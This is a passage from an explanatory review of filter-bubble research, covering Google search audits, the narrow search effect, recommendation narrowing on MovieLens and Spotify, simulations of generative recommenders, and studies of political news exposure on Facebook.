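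Pariser was therefore right that past behaviour can change what Google shows, but the results did not follow the user's politics. The familiar sites that appeared more often were mostly large and fairly centrist, because the small partisan sites that distinguished the "Republicans" from the "Democrats" almost never reached the first page. The user's city made more difference. Users in Democratic cities saw more liberal sources than users in Republican cities, whatever their own politics, mainly because Google favoured local news sites. A conservative in a liberal city would have seen somewhat more from the other side, and a liberal there somewhat less. Matter and colleagues compare this with the days when people bought whichever newspaper their town read.

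Google may have changed between 2013 and 2020, or an effect may appear only after several months of browsing. Matter and colleagues suggest that the large amount of election news also gave Google more to choose from. An audit of a search engine covers one period and one set of queries, and it can go out of date without anybody outside the company noticing.

### What real users saw and what they clicked

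Automated users can show what Google returns for a given query, but not which queries people make or which results they pick. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded both. Volunteers, 276 in 2018 and 459 in 2020, installed a browser extension that saved the results pages they saw during that year's American elections. The researchers also collected the results people followed and the other websites they visited.

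They gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| Partisan gap in news sources | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

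MSNBC and the magazine Mother Jones, both well to the left, are 0.073 apart on this scale, so the gap in what Google showed was small. The gap was larger in the results people chose from the page, and larger still in their browsing as a whole. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats, but Google did not show them more of it.

This is the strongest evidence against a partisan filter bubble in search, because it covers real people making their own searches. However, the researchers collected data only from desktop computers, and they scored partisanship by website, so two articles from the same newspaper counted as equally partisan even if they argued opposite cases. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2023 with slightly smaller samples and the same conclusion. Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan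 "filter bubble"*, quotes David Lazer, who co-wrote the study. He thinks Google could easily cater more to people's preferences by ranking their usual news sites first, and that "people might be happier that way".

Google may even mix audiences that would otherwise stay apart. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) looked at how varied the politics of each news site's visitors were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and reports an average variance of 2.92 among people who reached a site without Google and 3.59 among those who came through it. These figures describe each site's audience, though, and a site can have a mixed audience even if each of its readers sees only a narrow range of news.

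The larger audits suggest a different concern, that everybody gets the same few sources. Wan, Guo and colleagues (*Searching for Elected Officials*, 2025) ran daily searches from every congressional district for members of the House of Representatives during the last four months of 2020. Seven websites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2 per cent of the 302 million results. The partisan slant of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members. Sunstein might welcome so much shared material, but it gives the company that ranks the results a good deal of power over what the whole country reads.

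### Getting the answer you asked for

All the audits that compared accounts had to use the same queries for every account, to separate the effect of the user's profile from the effect of the query. But people choose their own search terms, and their beliefs influence the choice. Someone who thinks coffee is bad for them may search for "caffeine health risks", while someone who thinks it is good for them may search for "caffeine health benefits". Each will get relevant pages that mostly support what they already thought.

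Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people gave their opinions on caffeine, petrol prices, crime, nuclear energy, the coronavirus and bitcoin, then wrote a search term to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Only 9 to 34 per cent of terms leaned either way, depending on the topic. Those terms tended to lean towards the person's own opinion, though the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of those people said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

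The next experiments tested whether the wording matters. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have started with similar opinions on average. After the search, their opinions differed on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime and 1.39 for nuclear energy. To check whether the phrase alone was responsible, the researchers showed other participants the same balanced results under different search terms. Those participants' opinions did not differ by search term.

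The search could also affect what people did. Dutch students who had looked up the benefits or the risks of caffeine were offered an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about the benefits, 52 per cent took the caffeinated version, compared with 36 per cent of those who had read about the risks.

None of this depends on data about the user. A person could log out, delete every cookie and search from a library computer, and "nuclear energy is bad" would still return mostly reasons to think so. Anyone else who typed the phrase would get much the same page. This bubble therefore lacks two of Pariser's three marks, because the user is not alone in it and chose the words that produced it. It keeps the other, invisibility, because a page of relevant results gives little sign of what a different wording would have found. The search engine treats the query as the user's preference and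 follows it exactly, but the query is a poor record of what the person wanted, which was usually to find out whether, for example, coffee is good for them.

How often this happens in politics is less clear. A conference report on snurb.info describes about 305,000 search results in which right-leaning sources were prominent for Republican queries and left-leaning sources for Democratic and neutral ones. Robertson and colleagues found a small partisan gap in what Google showed people, much of which was explained by their queries and backgrounds. The gap's small size suggests either that most political queries are fairly neutral or that scores for whole websites miss differences between individual articles.

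### Broadening the results

Leung and Urminsky first tried to get users to correct the problem themselves. A second search did not help, apparently because people did not notice that the first had been one-sided. But the difference in opinion between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks fell from 1.67 points to 0.87 when the researchers asked them beforehand to imagine how the opposite search might change their minds.

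Changing the search results changed people's opinions without any effort on their part. In one experiment, people used a search engine the researchers had built to look up whether thinking declines with age. Half saw Google's results for their own query, and half saw a mixture of results from both sides. Those who saw the mixture had a more favourable view of older people's abilities afterwards (3.88 against 3.28). In another experiment, the engine alternated between results for the person's own query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", and opinions changed again. People did not find the broader results less useful or relevant in either experiment.

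A change in average opinion does not show that people who disagreed came closer together, but one experiment tested this more directly. For every point by which two people's views of caffeine differed before the search, they still differed by 0.64 points afterwards if they had used their own search terms, and by 0.55 if everyone had searched for benefits and risks together. The broader search weakened the influence of earlier beliefs only slightly. Caffeine is also an easy case, and Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects where people have strong political views. Where one side is false, as with the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, broader results could expose more people to the falsehood.

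The same problem can arise when an AI model writes the answer. Microsoft's 2023 AI version of Bing sometimes rewrote a one-sided query before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but one-sided questions about caffeine still moved people's opinions. One-sided questions to ChatGPT did too, even though its answers mentioned the other side. That version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ today. The remedy was a simple change of instructions. The researchers gave 793 people one of two chatbots, one instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives, both in about 250 words. The broader answers again changed opinions about ageing, and people rated them as useful as the narrower ones.

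The autonomy objection to changes like these is fairly weak. Most people in the experiments were not trying to confirm anything, and an engine that alternates results still gives them half of what they asked for. In a survey of 101 people, 84 per cent said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, which would leave the decision to them. Whoever runs the engine would still have to decide what the broad version of a query is, which is easy for caffeine and much harder for abortion.

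### Should researchers drop the filter bubble?

Bruns thinks the audits have settled the question for search. By 2019 he considered personalisation there "exceptionally limited". He argues that the filter bubble concept survives mainly because politicians and journalists find it useful, and that it draws researchers away from more important questions. In his view Pariser and Sunstein, who are deeply engaged in politics, also mistake their own habits for everyone's, when most people go online for many reasons and come across politics by accident.

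Dahlgren has nine objections. The most damaging is that defenders of the filter bubble can claim that personalisation cuts people off from opposing views and polarises society, which is interesting but speculative, and then retreat when challenged to the true but trivial claim that it gives two people different results. Dahlgren also draws on research into selective exposure, which finds that people moderately prefer material that agrees with them but seldom avoid material that does not. People also use several media, so a bubble on one site need not cut them off. And representative democracy was designed so that citizens would not have to follow every issue.

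Much of Dahlgren's argument is right. The woman whose search for BP returned investment advice could still have learned of the spill from the television news. But the claim that a system gives people more of what they already agree with falls between Dahlgren's two, and is neither trivial nor hopelessly speculative. Matter and colleagues tested it directly and found that Google personalised results based on past visits but not on ideology. Their result also suggests that Bruns's description of personalisation in search was too sweeping, at least for election news in 2020.

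Researchers have responded to the vagueness of "filter bubble" by defining it. Krafft and colleagues say a harmful bubble must meet four conditions, each of which can be checked: personalisation, little overlap between what different people see, political content, and no other sources of news. Bruns says a filter bubble forms when a group of people choose to communicate mainly with one another. His definition leaves out the algorithm and makes the bubble its members' choice, so we would learn little about Pariser's claim from evidence that such groups are rare.

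The narrow search effect also complicates Dahlgren's point about avoidance. Participants missed opposing material because they had not searched for it, not because they were avoiding it, and many changed their minds when they saw it. People can therefore end up with one-sided information even when they have no wish to avoid the other side and the search engine doesn't profile them.

Audits have given so little support to the idea that Google builds a bubble around each user's politics that researchers could reasonably drop it unless a new audit finds one. This conclusion does not extend to social media. A search query contains most of the information needed to identify what someone wants, so a profile adds little. Because a feed has no query, the platform has to infer what the user wants from their past behaviour and contacts.

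## Films, music and podcasts: how recommendations narrow what one person consumes

Services such as Netflix and Spotify also have to guess what people want from their past behavior. Entertainment is a good place to look for narrowing because politics does not complicate the measurement. Few people avoid jazz for political reasons, whereas a reader may avoid a newspaper because it supports a party they dislike.

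### How a small preference can fill a feed

An invented example shows how a feed could narrow while its user's taste stays the same. The feed has two genres, A and B, and starts out evenly divided between them. The user clicks on 60 per cent of the items they see from A and 50 per cent of those from B. In each later round, each genre's share of the feed equals its share of the clicks in the previous round.

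In a first round of 100 items, the user clicks on 30 of the 50 from A and 25 of the 50 from B. A has 30 of the 55 clicks, so it fills about 55 per cent of the second round. There it attracts more clicks than B partly because the user likes it more and partly because there is more of it. If *a* is A's share of the feed in one round, its share in the next is

0.6*a* / (0.6*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*))

Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of A's share to B's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After 10 rounds the ratio is about 6.2 to 1, and A fills 86 per cent of the feed. After 20 rounds A fills 97 per cent. The user would still click on half of the items from B, but now rarely sees any.

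The system goes wrong by counting clicks without allowing for how often it showed each genre. The click rate per showing would stay at 60 per cent for A and 50 per cent for the other genre however lopsided the feed became, and a feed that showed genres in proportion to those rates would settle at 55 per cent A. Better counting does not guarantee variety, though, because a feed that always showed the genre with the higher rate would show only A once it had enough data to tell that A was ahead.

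One remedy is to reserve some slots for exploration and fill them without regard to past clicks. If a fifth of the slots are split evenly between the genres and the rest follow the clicks, the feed settles at about 66 per cent A. With a tenth reserved, it settles at 77 per cent. Reserving a fifth loses few clicks, since that feed gets about 57 per 100 items and a feed of only A gets 60. The reserved slots also give the system better information about the user's taste, because they show both genres equally often and so the clicks there reflect taste alone.

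Real recommender systems are far more complicated than this, and real people get bored, unlike the invented user. Researchers have to observe people to find out whether their consumption narrows in this way.

### Film viewers who ignored the advice

MovieLens, a website run by the University of Minnesota, recommends films to people based on the films they have rated. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) was the first study to measure narrowing for individual users of the site. The team, led by the computer scientist Tien Nguyen, had 17 years of data, according to *Communications of the ACM*. They measured how similar films were in content by comparing the descriptive tags that users had given them.

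To prepare their data, Tien Nguyen's team (2014) threw out each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the person's taste. They also threw out ratings from the next three months, when new users might be rating films they had seen before joining. They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. People who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks formed the "following" group, and people who had never taken any formed the "ignoring" group.

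The films that MovieLens recommended, and those that people rated, became slightly more alike over time. But the range of films narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them. Nguyen and Hui add that followers also gave their films better ratings. Nguyen suggested that people left to themselves narrow more because they do not like to take a risk on an unfamiliar film. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, later built a simulation in which people also narrowed their choices without any recommendations. In that simulation, recommendations widened what each person consumed but made different people's choices more alike.

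The MovieLens users chose whether to follow recommendations, so those who did may have been more adventurous from the start. The study is therefore weak evidence that recommendations broaden anybody's taste. It is much better evidence that taste can narrow without them, because people who took no recommendations narrowed too. A researcher who finds that someone's choices have narrowed over the years cannot assume that the recommender system is to blame.

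### Music that Spotify picks

On Spotify, by contrast, recommendations are associated with narrower listening. For *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues had access to the listening history of over 100 million people, who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days of July 2019. The researchers, all of whom worked for Spotify, focused on paying subscribers because the company limits what other users can choose.

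Spotify represents each song as an arrow in a space of 40 dimensions. It learns the arrows from more than 850 million playlists, so that songs people often put together point in similar directions. Anderson and colleagues averaged the arrows of all the songs a person had played, then measured how closely each song pointed in the direction of that average, using the cosine of the angle between them. Lower scores mean more variety. Someone who plays one song over and over scores 1, while someone who splits their time equally between two songs with arrows of the same length at right angles scores 0.71. A simple count of songs would not distinguish a person with two Beatles tracks from a person with a funk track and a Gregorian chant.

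The researchers scored how varied each person's listening was, separately for music they had found themselves, for instance by searching or from their own collection, and for music Spotify had selected for them. For the vast majority, the music they had found themselves was more varied. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also moved away from Spotify's selections and towards their own playlists.

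Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the recommendations caused any of this. People may choose a recommended playlist when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. The music classed as selected by Spotify also included playlists by human editors, so the comparison does not isolate personalisation. This matters because *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push the diversity of people's listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener.

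The result also depends on what we compare streaming with. *Follow the guides* compared users' listening with what popular French radio stations played and found that the stations usually repeated themselves more, though they often played more songs by less popular artists. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who took up streaming began listening to more music and a greater variety of it. Someone may therefore hear less variety from Spotify's playlists than from their own and still hear more variety overall than before they subscribed.

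Spotify has a commercial reason to care about variety. Among its least active subscribers, the share who had left after a year was 30 percentage points above the company's average for the narrowest listeners and 5 points above it for the broadest. Among the most active free users, the broadest listeners were 35 percentage points more likely than the narrowest to start paying. These figures don't show whether variety keeps people interested or whether keen music lovers both explore more and stay longer.

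In the short run, however, the company gains from giving people what is closest to their taste. Anderson and colleagues ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 free users who opened playlists of songs from a particular decade. Ordering the songs by similarity to the user's taste, instead of by popularity, led people with broad tastes to play 10 per cent more songs and people with narrow tastes to play 26 per cent more. A company that looked only at this week's plays would therefore personalise most for the people who already heard the least variety. The experiment did not test whether this narrowed their listening.

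### A randomised test with podcasts

The best evidence that personalisation itself can narrow what one person consumes comes from a larger experiment on the same service. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, the app's home screen offered them ten "Podcasts to Try". Spotify randomly divided the users into two groups. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of their own sex, age group and country.

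To measure within-user diversity, Holtz and colleagues sorted podcasts into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated the entropy of each person's listening:

entropy = −Σ *s* ln *s*

Here *s* is the share of the person's listening in each category. A person who listens to only one category scores 0, and a person who listens equally to two scores 0.69. For between-user diversity, the researchers measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average mix.

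| | Change with personalised recommendations |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| People who streamed at least one podcast | +36.33% |
| Within-user diversity, people who streamed a podcast | −11.51% |
| Within-user diversity, everyone in the experiment | +21.16% |
| Between-user diversity, people who streamed a podcast | +5.96% |

One figure for within-user diversity rises and the other falls because the average across all users counts people who played nothing as 0. Personalisation led more people to try a podcast, which raised that average. Among people who listened, those with personalised recommendations played podcasts from fewer categories.

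The second comparison is not quite fair, because personalisation drew in people who would otherwise have played nothing, so the listeners in the two groups differed. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either case. Entropy fell for this group too, by 0.070. The estimate depends on how well age, sex and account age can identify such people.

The category tags also distort the measure of diversity. *World's Best Parents* has four tags, so Spotify counts one episode as a quarter of a stream in each category. A person who played only that episode would score 1.39, twice the score of someone who played one comedy podcast and one true crime podcast. If the neural network tended to pick podcasts with fewer tags, some of the apparent narrowing would come from the tags. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine how much.

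Even so, the overall result looks like the case in which Ann and Ben each narrow around their own taste. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, recommendations made people more alike. The comparison group probably explains part of the difference. Its members saw the same ten hits as everyone else of their sex, age group and country, so almost any personalised list would have made people less alike. Personalisation also spread listening more evenly between popular and less popular podcasts. Holtz and colleagues mention an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found roughly the reverse, with individual diversity steady or higher and overall diversity lower. They attribute the contrast to differences in algorithms, settings and measures.

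Spotify calculated the recommendations before the experiment and never updated them, and the shelf disappeared once a person had played a podcast, so the experiment did not involve the feedback loop of the worked example. The narrowing came from a single round of personalisation, and repeated rounds might have increased it.

Holtz and colleagues thought the recommendations might have changed what people wanted, because within-user diversity was also 3.31 per cent lower for podcasts that people had started from other parts of the app. But the same pattern would appear if people discovered a programme on the home screen and later searched for the next episode. The personalised recommendations narrowed what people heard during the two-week experiment, but the differences between the groups shrank quickly once it ended, and some disappeared, so the recommendations apparently had no lasting effect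 on taste.

### What simulations add

Simulations can run the loop many times, which experiments on real users rarely do. *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2020) describes a simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, who compared six ways of recommending items, including by popularity and at random. They found that a system makes its users behave more alike if it learns from people who have already been following recommendations. This resembles the error in the worked example, where the system treats clicks it helped produce as independent evidence of taste.

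Researchers can also simulate a user with fixed tastes, then rerun the simulation with the same user and a different recommendation system. But the results depend on what the researchers assume about people. If the user in the worked example got tired of A after five items in a row, the feed would stay mixed. A simulation can therefore show that a mechanism is enough to cause narrowing, but not how often it does so among real listeners.

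Recent studies try to make the artificial users more lifelike by having a language model play them. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines generative recommenders, which large companies have begun to use. "Information cocoon" is Sunstein's term for a narrowed supply of information. A traditional system gives every item its own identifier and scores the candidates one by one. A generative recommender describes each item by a short series of codes, roughly from general to specific, and produces the series one code at a time, much as a language model produces text. Many items share their first codes, so a system that keeps starting with the same code could leave out a whole section of the catalogue.

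Yang and colleagues built about 5,000 artificial shoppers from Amazon reviews of office products and about 20,000 from reviews of toys. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper received five suggestions and picked one, and the researchers then retrained the system on the results. In most cases, the range of categories shown to shoppers shrank, usually faster with the two traditional systems than with the two generative ones. The table gives the average overlap between two shoppers' lists in the last round. Two five-item lists that share one item have an overlap of 0.11.

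| System | Office products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative systems are generally less prone to narrowing. Their results for office products support this, but for toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four systems. Larger generative models kept more variety than smaller ones. The shoppers had to choose one of five suggestions every time, so they could not leave when bored, as a real person would. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (Wang, Huang and Sang, 2025) tested seven news recommenders over several rounds and also found that most narrowed the range of topics.

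### Trying to get out

A feed may be narrow because the system confines the user or because the user never looks for anything else. In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes by running each simulated user twice. In the first run, the user deliberately picks some films or books outside their usual taste, and in the second, the user relies heavily on the system's suggestions. The researchers then divide the number of categories recommended to the exploring users by the number recommended to the passive ones, so 12 categories against 8 would give 1.5. A result near 1 means that the system hardly responds to attempts to escape.

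In one comparison, making users more exploratory slowed the narrowing more than switching recommender systems did. Feng and colleagues also found that predicting people's choices accurately conflicted with letting them escape the narrowing, and that mildly random recommendations did little to help.

This last finding follows partly from how the researchers define escape, so it is weaker evidence against reserving slots for exploration than it seems. If random suggestions added two categories to every list, explorers would go from seeing 12 to 14 and passive users from 8 to 10. The ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, although everybody would see more variety. If the lists were equally long, a system that chose everything at random would score about 1, the same as one that trapped its users completely. The ratio is useful for measuring whether a system responds when people try to change what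 they see, but reserved slots are meant for people who are not trying.

### Narrower, or better served?

A narrower diet may simply suit people better. Someone who tries ten kinds of music and loves two will probably listen to less variety afterwards and enjoy it more. The breadth of people's listening on Spotify was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. In a 2016 thesis, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies*, Tien Nguyen found that people with different personalities wanted different amounts of diversity in their recommendations. The personalised podcast recommendations also increased the number of people who listened to any podcast by over a third.

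This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every fall in diversity as harm, but it does not resolve the problem in the worked example. The user there does prefer A, and the feed gets more clicks as it fills with A, yet a feed that is 97 per cent A greatly exaggerates a preference of 60 to 50.

A company could test whether a narrow feed serves an existing taste, leaves out things people would have liked, or changes what they like. It could randomly give some new users a narrow feed for a year and others a broad one, then let everyone choose freely from the same full catalogue. If the narrow feed had only served an existing taste, both groups should choose much the same things, and people with the broad feed should have skipped most of the extra material. If it had left out things people would have liked, its users should take them up once they were available and rate them highly. If it had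 changed what people liked, its users would keep choosing narrowly while the others did not, which would fit Sunstein's argument about preferences.

The podcast experiment is a short version of this test, and its result is evidence against a lasting change of taste, at least after two weeks. A service could easily gather more evidence by using reserved slots to keep offering each person a few unfamiliar items and recording whether they choose them. It could then reserve more slots for people who use them and fewer for people who never do. This would respect differences in how much variety people want but do little for someone whose taste the feed had already narrowed.

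## Facebook: friends, ranking and clicks as sources of one-sided news

Three filters determine which political news people read on Facebook. For example, a liberal will read a conservative newspaper's article about taxes there only if someone she is connected to shares it, Facebook ranks it high enough for her to reach it, and she clicks on it. Pariser's filter bubble concerns only the second filter, the ranking.

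### What each filter removed in 2014

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), the Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured all three filters. They studied 10.1 million American adults who had stated a political leaning on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, these people and other American users shared about 7 million different links. The researchers used software to pick out "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and kept the 226,000 stories that at least 20 users with a stated leaning had shared. They scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it. A story was cross-cutting for a liberal if mainly conservatives shared it, and vice versa.

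The first two rows of the table come from the paper, and the other two from the team's summary on Facebook's research site, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015). The summary's figures for friends are one point lower than the paper's.

| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If random users had shared it | about 45% | about 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
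| Shown in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Friends made by far the biggest difference for liberals and a much smaller one for conservatives. Both groups had similar proportions of friends from the other side (a median of 20 per cent for liberals and 18 per cent for conservatives, among friends who stated a leaning), but liberals had fewer friends who shared the other side's news.

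Bakshy and colleagues isolated the effect of ranking by comparing cross-cutting and congenial stories that friends had shared. Liberals were 8 per cent less likely to see a cross-cutting story than a congenial one, and conservatives 5 per cent. These are relative figures. Roughly a quarter of the stories that friends shared appeared on a user's screen, so if a congenial story had a 25 per cent chance of appearing for a liberal, a cross-cutting one would have had a 23 per cent chance. After adjusting for a story's position in the feed, the study found that liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story that appeared on their screen than on a congenial one, and conservatives 17 per cent.

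The paper concludes that people's choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. That is true of the conservatives. For liberals, the ranking had a slightly larger effect than the clicking, 8 per cent against 6. (A short summary that *Science* printed with the paper gives losses of 15 and 70 per cent, which do not match the paper's results.)

### Two objections to the comparison

Critics attacked the sample on the day the paper came out. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, found in the supplement that only 9 per cent of adult American users stated a political view on their profiles, and that the researchers could place only 46 per cent of those answers on a scale from liberal to conservative. That leaves about 4 per cent of users, and the study also required them to log in at least four days a week. People who state their politics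 on their profiles probably treat political news differently from other users, so even a sample of 10 million may not represent the rest.

The researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that people with declared politics were the group most relevant to worries about echo chambers. They said 25 per cent of active adult users had an identifiable leaning, evidently counting from a much smaller base than Hargittai did. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that people with weaker leanings had more cross-cutting news at every stage. If that is right, the sample probably makes the ordinary user's feed look more one-sided than it was, but this does not show whether ranking or clicking matters more for ordinary users. An early version of the study claimed to "conclusively establish" the answer for Facebook in general, but the printed version limits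 the claim to the population studied.

The other objection would apply even to a perfect sample. In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig argued that ranking and choice can't be weighed against each other because they are steps in a sequence. Users choose from the stories left after ranking. Sandvig compared the paper to a study of coal miners who smoked that found smoking less dangerous than mining. The steps also influence each other. Facebook used past clicks to rank stories, and a link at the top of the feed was 10 to 15 per cent more likely to be clicked than the same link in fortieth place. If a liberal rarely clicks on conservative stories and Facebook therefore shows her fewer, the loss appears in the table under ranking, although her own behaviour contributed to it.

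The figures are still a useful record of where stories disappeared, but the headlines used them to assign blame, and they are a poor basis for that. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing (2023) later acknowledged that the conclusion he had written ignored Facebook's friend suggestions, which may help determine who is in the network.

A feed can also omit a subject, which the cross-cutting share does not measure. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci recalled in Noema that in August 2014 her Facebook feed was full of people pouring ice water over themselves for charity. Her friends were posting furiously about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, but she saw those posts only on Twitter. Even if stories about Ferguson had come equally from left and right, Facebook could still have ranked them below the ice water posts. Sunstein's argument also covers this kind of omission.

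### Political news across the whole platform

For the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics work with its own researchers to study its users. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the analysis. Meta could not block publication, but it did influence what they studied. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the work rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda".

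One of the resulting papers, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), repeated the 2015 exercise without its sampling problem. It used aggregated data on 208 million American users, whose politics Facebook's software estimated, and tracked 640,000 political news stories from September 2020 to the end of January 2021. The researchers changed nobody's feed and did not measure attitudes, so the study provides evidence only about exposure and its causes.

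Their main measure is a segregation index, which is based on the conservative share of each story's audience. The index is the average share for the stories conservatives saw minus the average share for the stories liberals saw. It is 0 if both groups see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common. For example, if 80 conservatives and 20 liberals see story A, while 20 conservatives and 80 liberals see story B, the average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the conservatives and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for the liberals, so the index is 0.36. On Facebook, the index was around 0.35 when the researchers treated all stories from one website as a single item.

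Counted in this way, segregation rose between what users could have seen and what the ranking showed them, and rose again for what they engaged with. Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, objected to the counting behind this apparent evidence for a filter bubble. If stories A and B are both YouTube videos, YouTube's audience is 100 conservatives and 100 liberals, and the index falls from 0.36 to 0, although nobody has watched anything different. When González-Bailón and colleagues counted each story separately, segregation was much higher at every stage, but the ranking made no meaningful difference to it overall.

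González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for stories shared by friends and by pages (public accounts such as those of newspapers and politicians), but sharply reduced it for stories shared in groups. The cluster of stories with an almost entirely conservative audience also grew after ranking, whichever way they counted.

Messing's argument about measurement is more convincing, since the original paper itself warned that counting by website understates segregation. But the reply identifies a difference between users that an average would miss. The ranking may well make the feed more one-sided for a person who follows many pages and belongs to no groups. The ranking's effect can also change direction over time. In 2014 it slightly reduced the liberal news that conservatives saw. By 2020, according to Messing's longer article,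 conservatives saw more liberal news in their feeds than they would have from their friends' sharing alone, perhaps because Facebook was demoting posts that came close to breaking its rules and more of those posts were conservative.

Pages and groups were much more politically segregated than friends. People's friends come from school, work and family, where politics is only one consideration, but people join a political group because of its politics. Choosing groups this way is selective exposure, and it took place before Facebook ranked any posts.

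### Three experiments on the feed

Other teams in the project changed people's feeds at random, which deals with Sandvig's objection. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first described the normal feed. In the summer of 2020, the median American user got 50.4 per cent of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, and news 6.7 per cent.

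Nyhan and colleagues then recruited 23,377 users and, from 24 September to 23 December, moved everything from like-minded sources lower in the feed for half of them. For a conservative user, this included a conservative cousin's holiday photographs as well as articles, because posts can signal political identity without mentioning politics.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed over the same three months and left the others with the normal ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook, and a parallel experiment ran on Instagram. In a third experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts. Iyer gives the resulting mix for the second and third experiments.

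| Average share of the Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |
| Chronological order | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |

In the chronological feed, like-minded and cross-cutting sources both made up a smaller share of posts, while sources with no clear leaning made up a larger one. There were about 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one in both the normal and chronological feeds. Facebook's algorithm therefore favoured partisan sources over moderate ones without changing the balance between the two sides, whereas a filter bubble should reduce cross-cutting posts the most. These figures cover posts of every kind. For political posts, Messing points out that the supplement shows the ranking reducing exposure to like-minded sources.

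The chronological feed also reduced uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, but it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People with this feed spent much less time on both platforms, and according to Fortune (2023) they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites.

None of the three changes had a measurable effect on affective polarisation or on people's positions on issues. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight attitudes in all, including belief in false claims, and could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, but none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

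Participants who saw fewer like-minded posts partly offset the treatment, because they were more likely to react to each one they did see and less likely to react to each post from the other side. Lazer, who worked on all four papers published in July 2023, told Fortune that the algorithms were "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do".

### Why so little changed

The like-minded experiment added less political disagreement than its percentages suggest. The average participant normally saw 267 posts a day, about 55 of them from the other side. Participants whose feeds ranked like-minded sources lower saw about 71 out of 255. If the typical 7 per cent or so of those 16 extra posts were news, the treatment added about one news item a day from the other side. An increase that small was unlikely to change many minds in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

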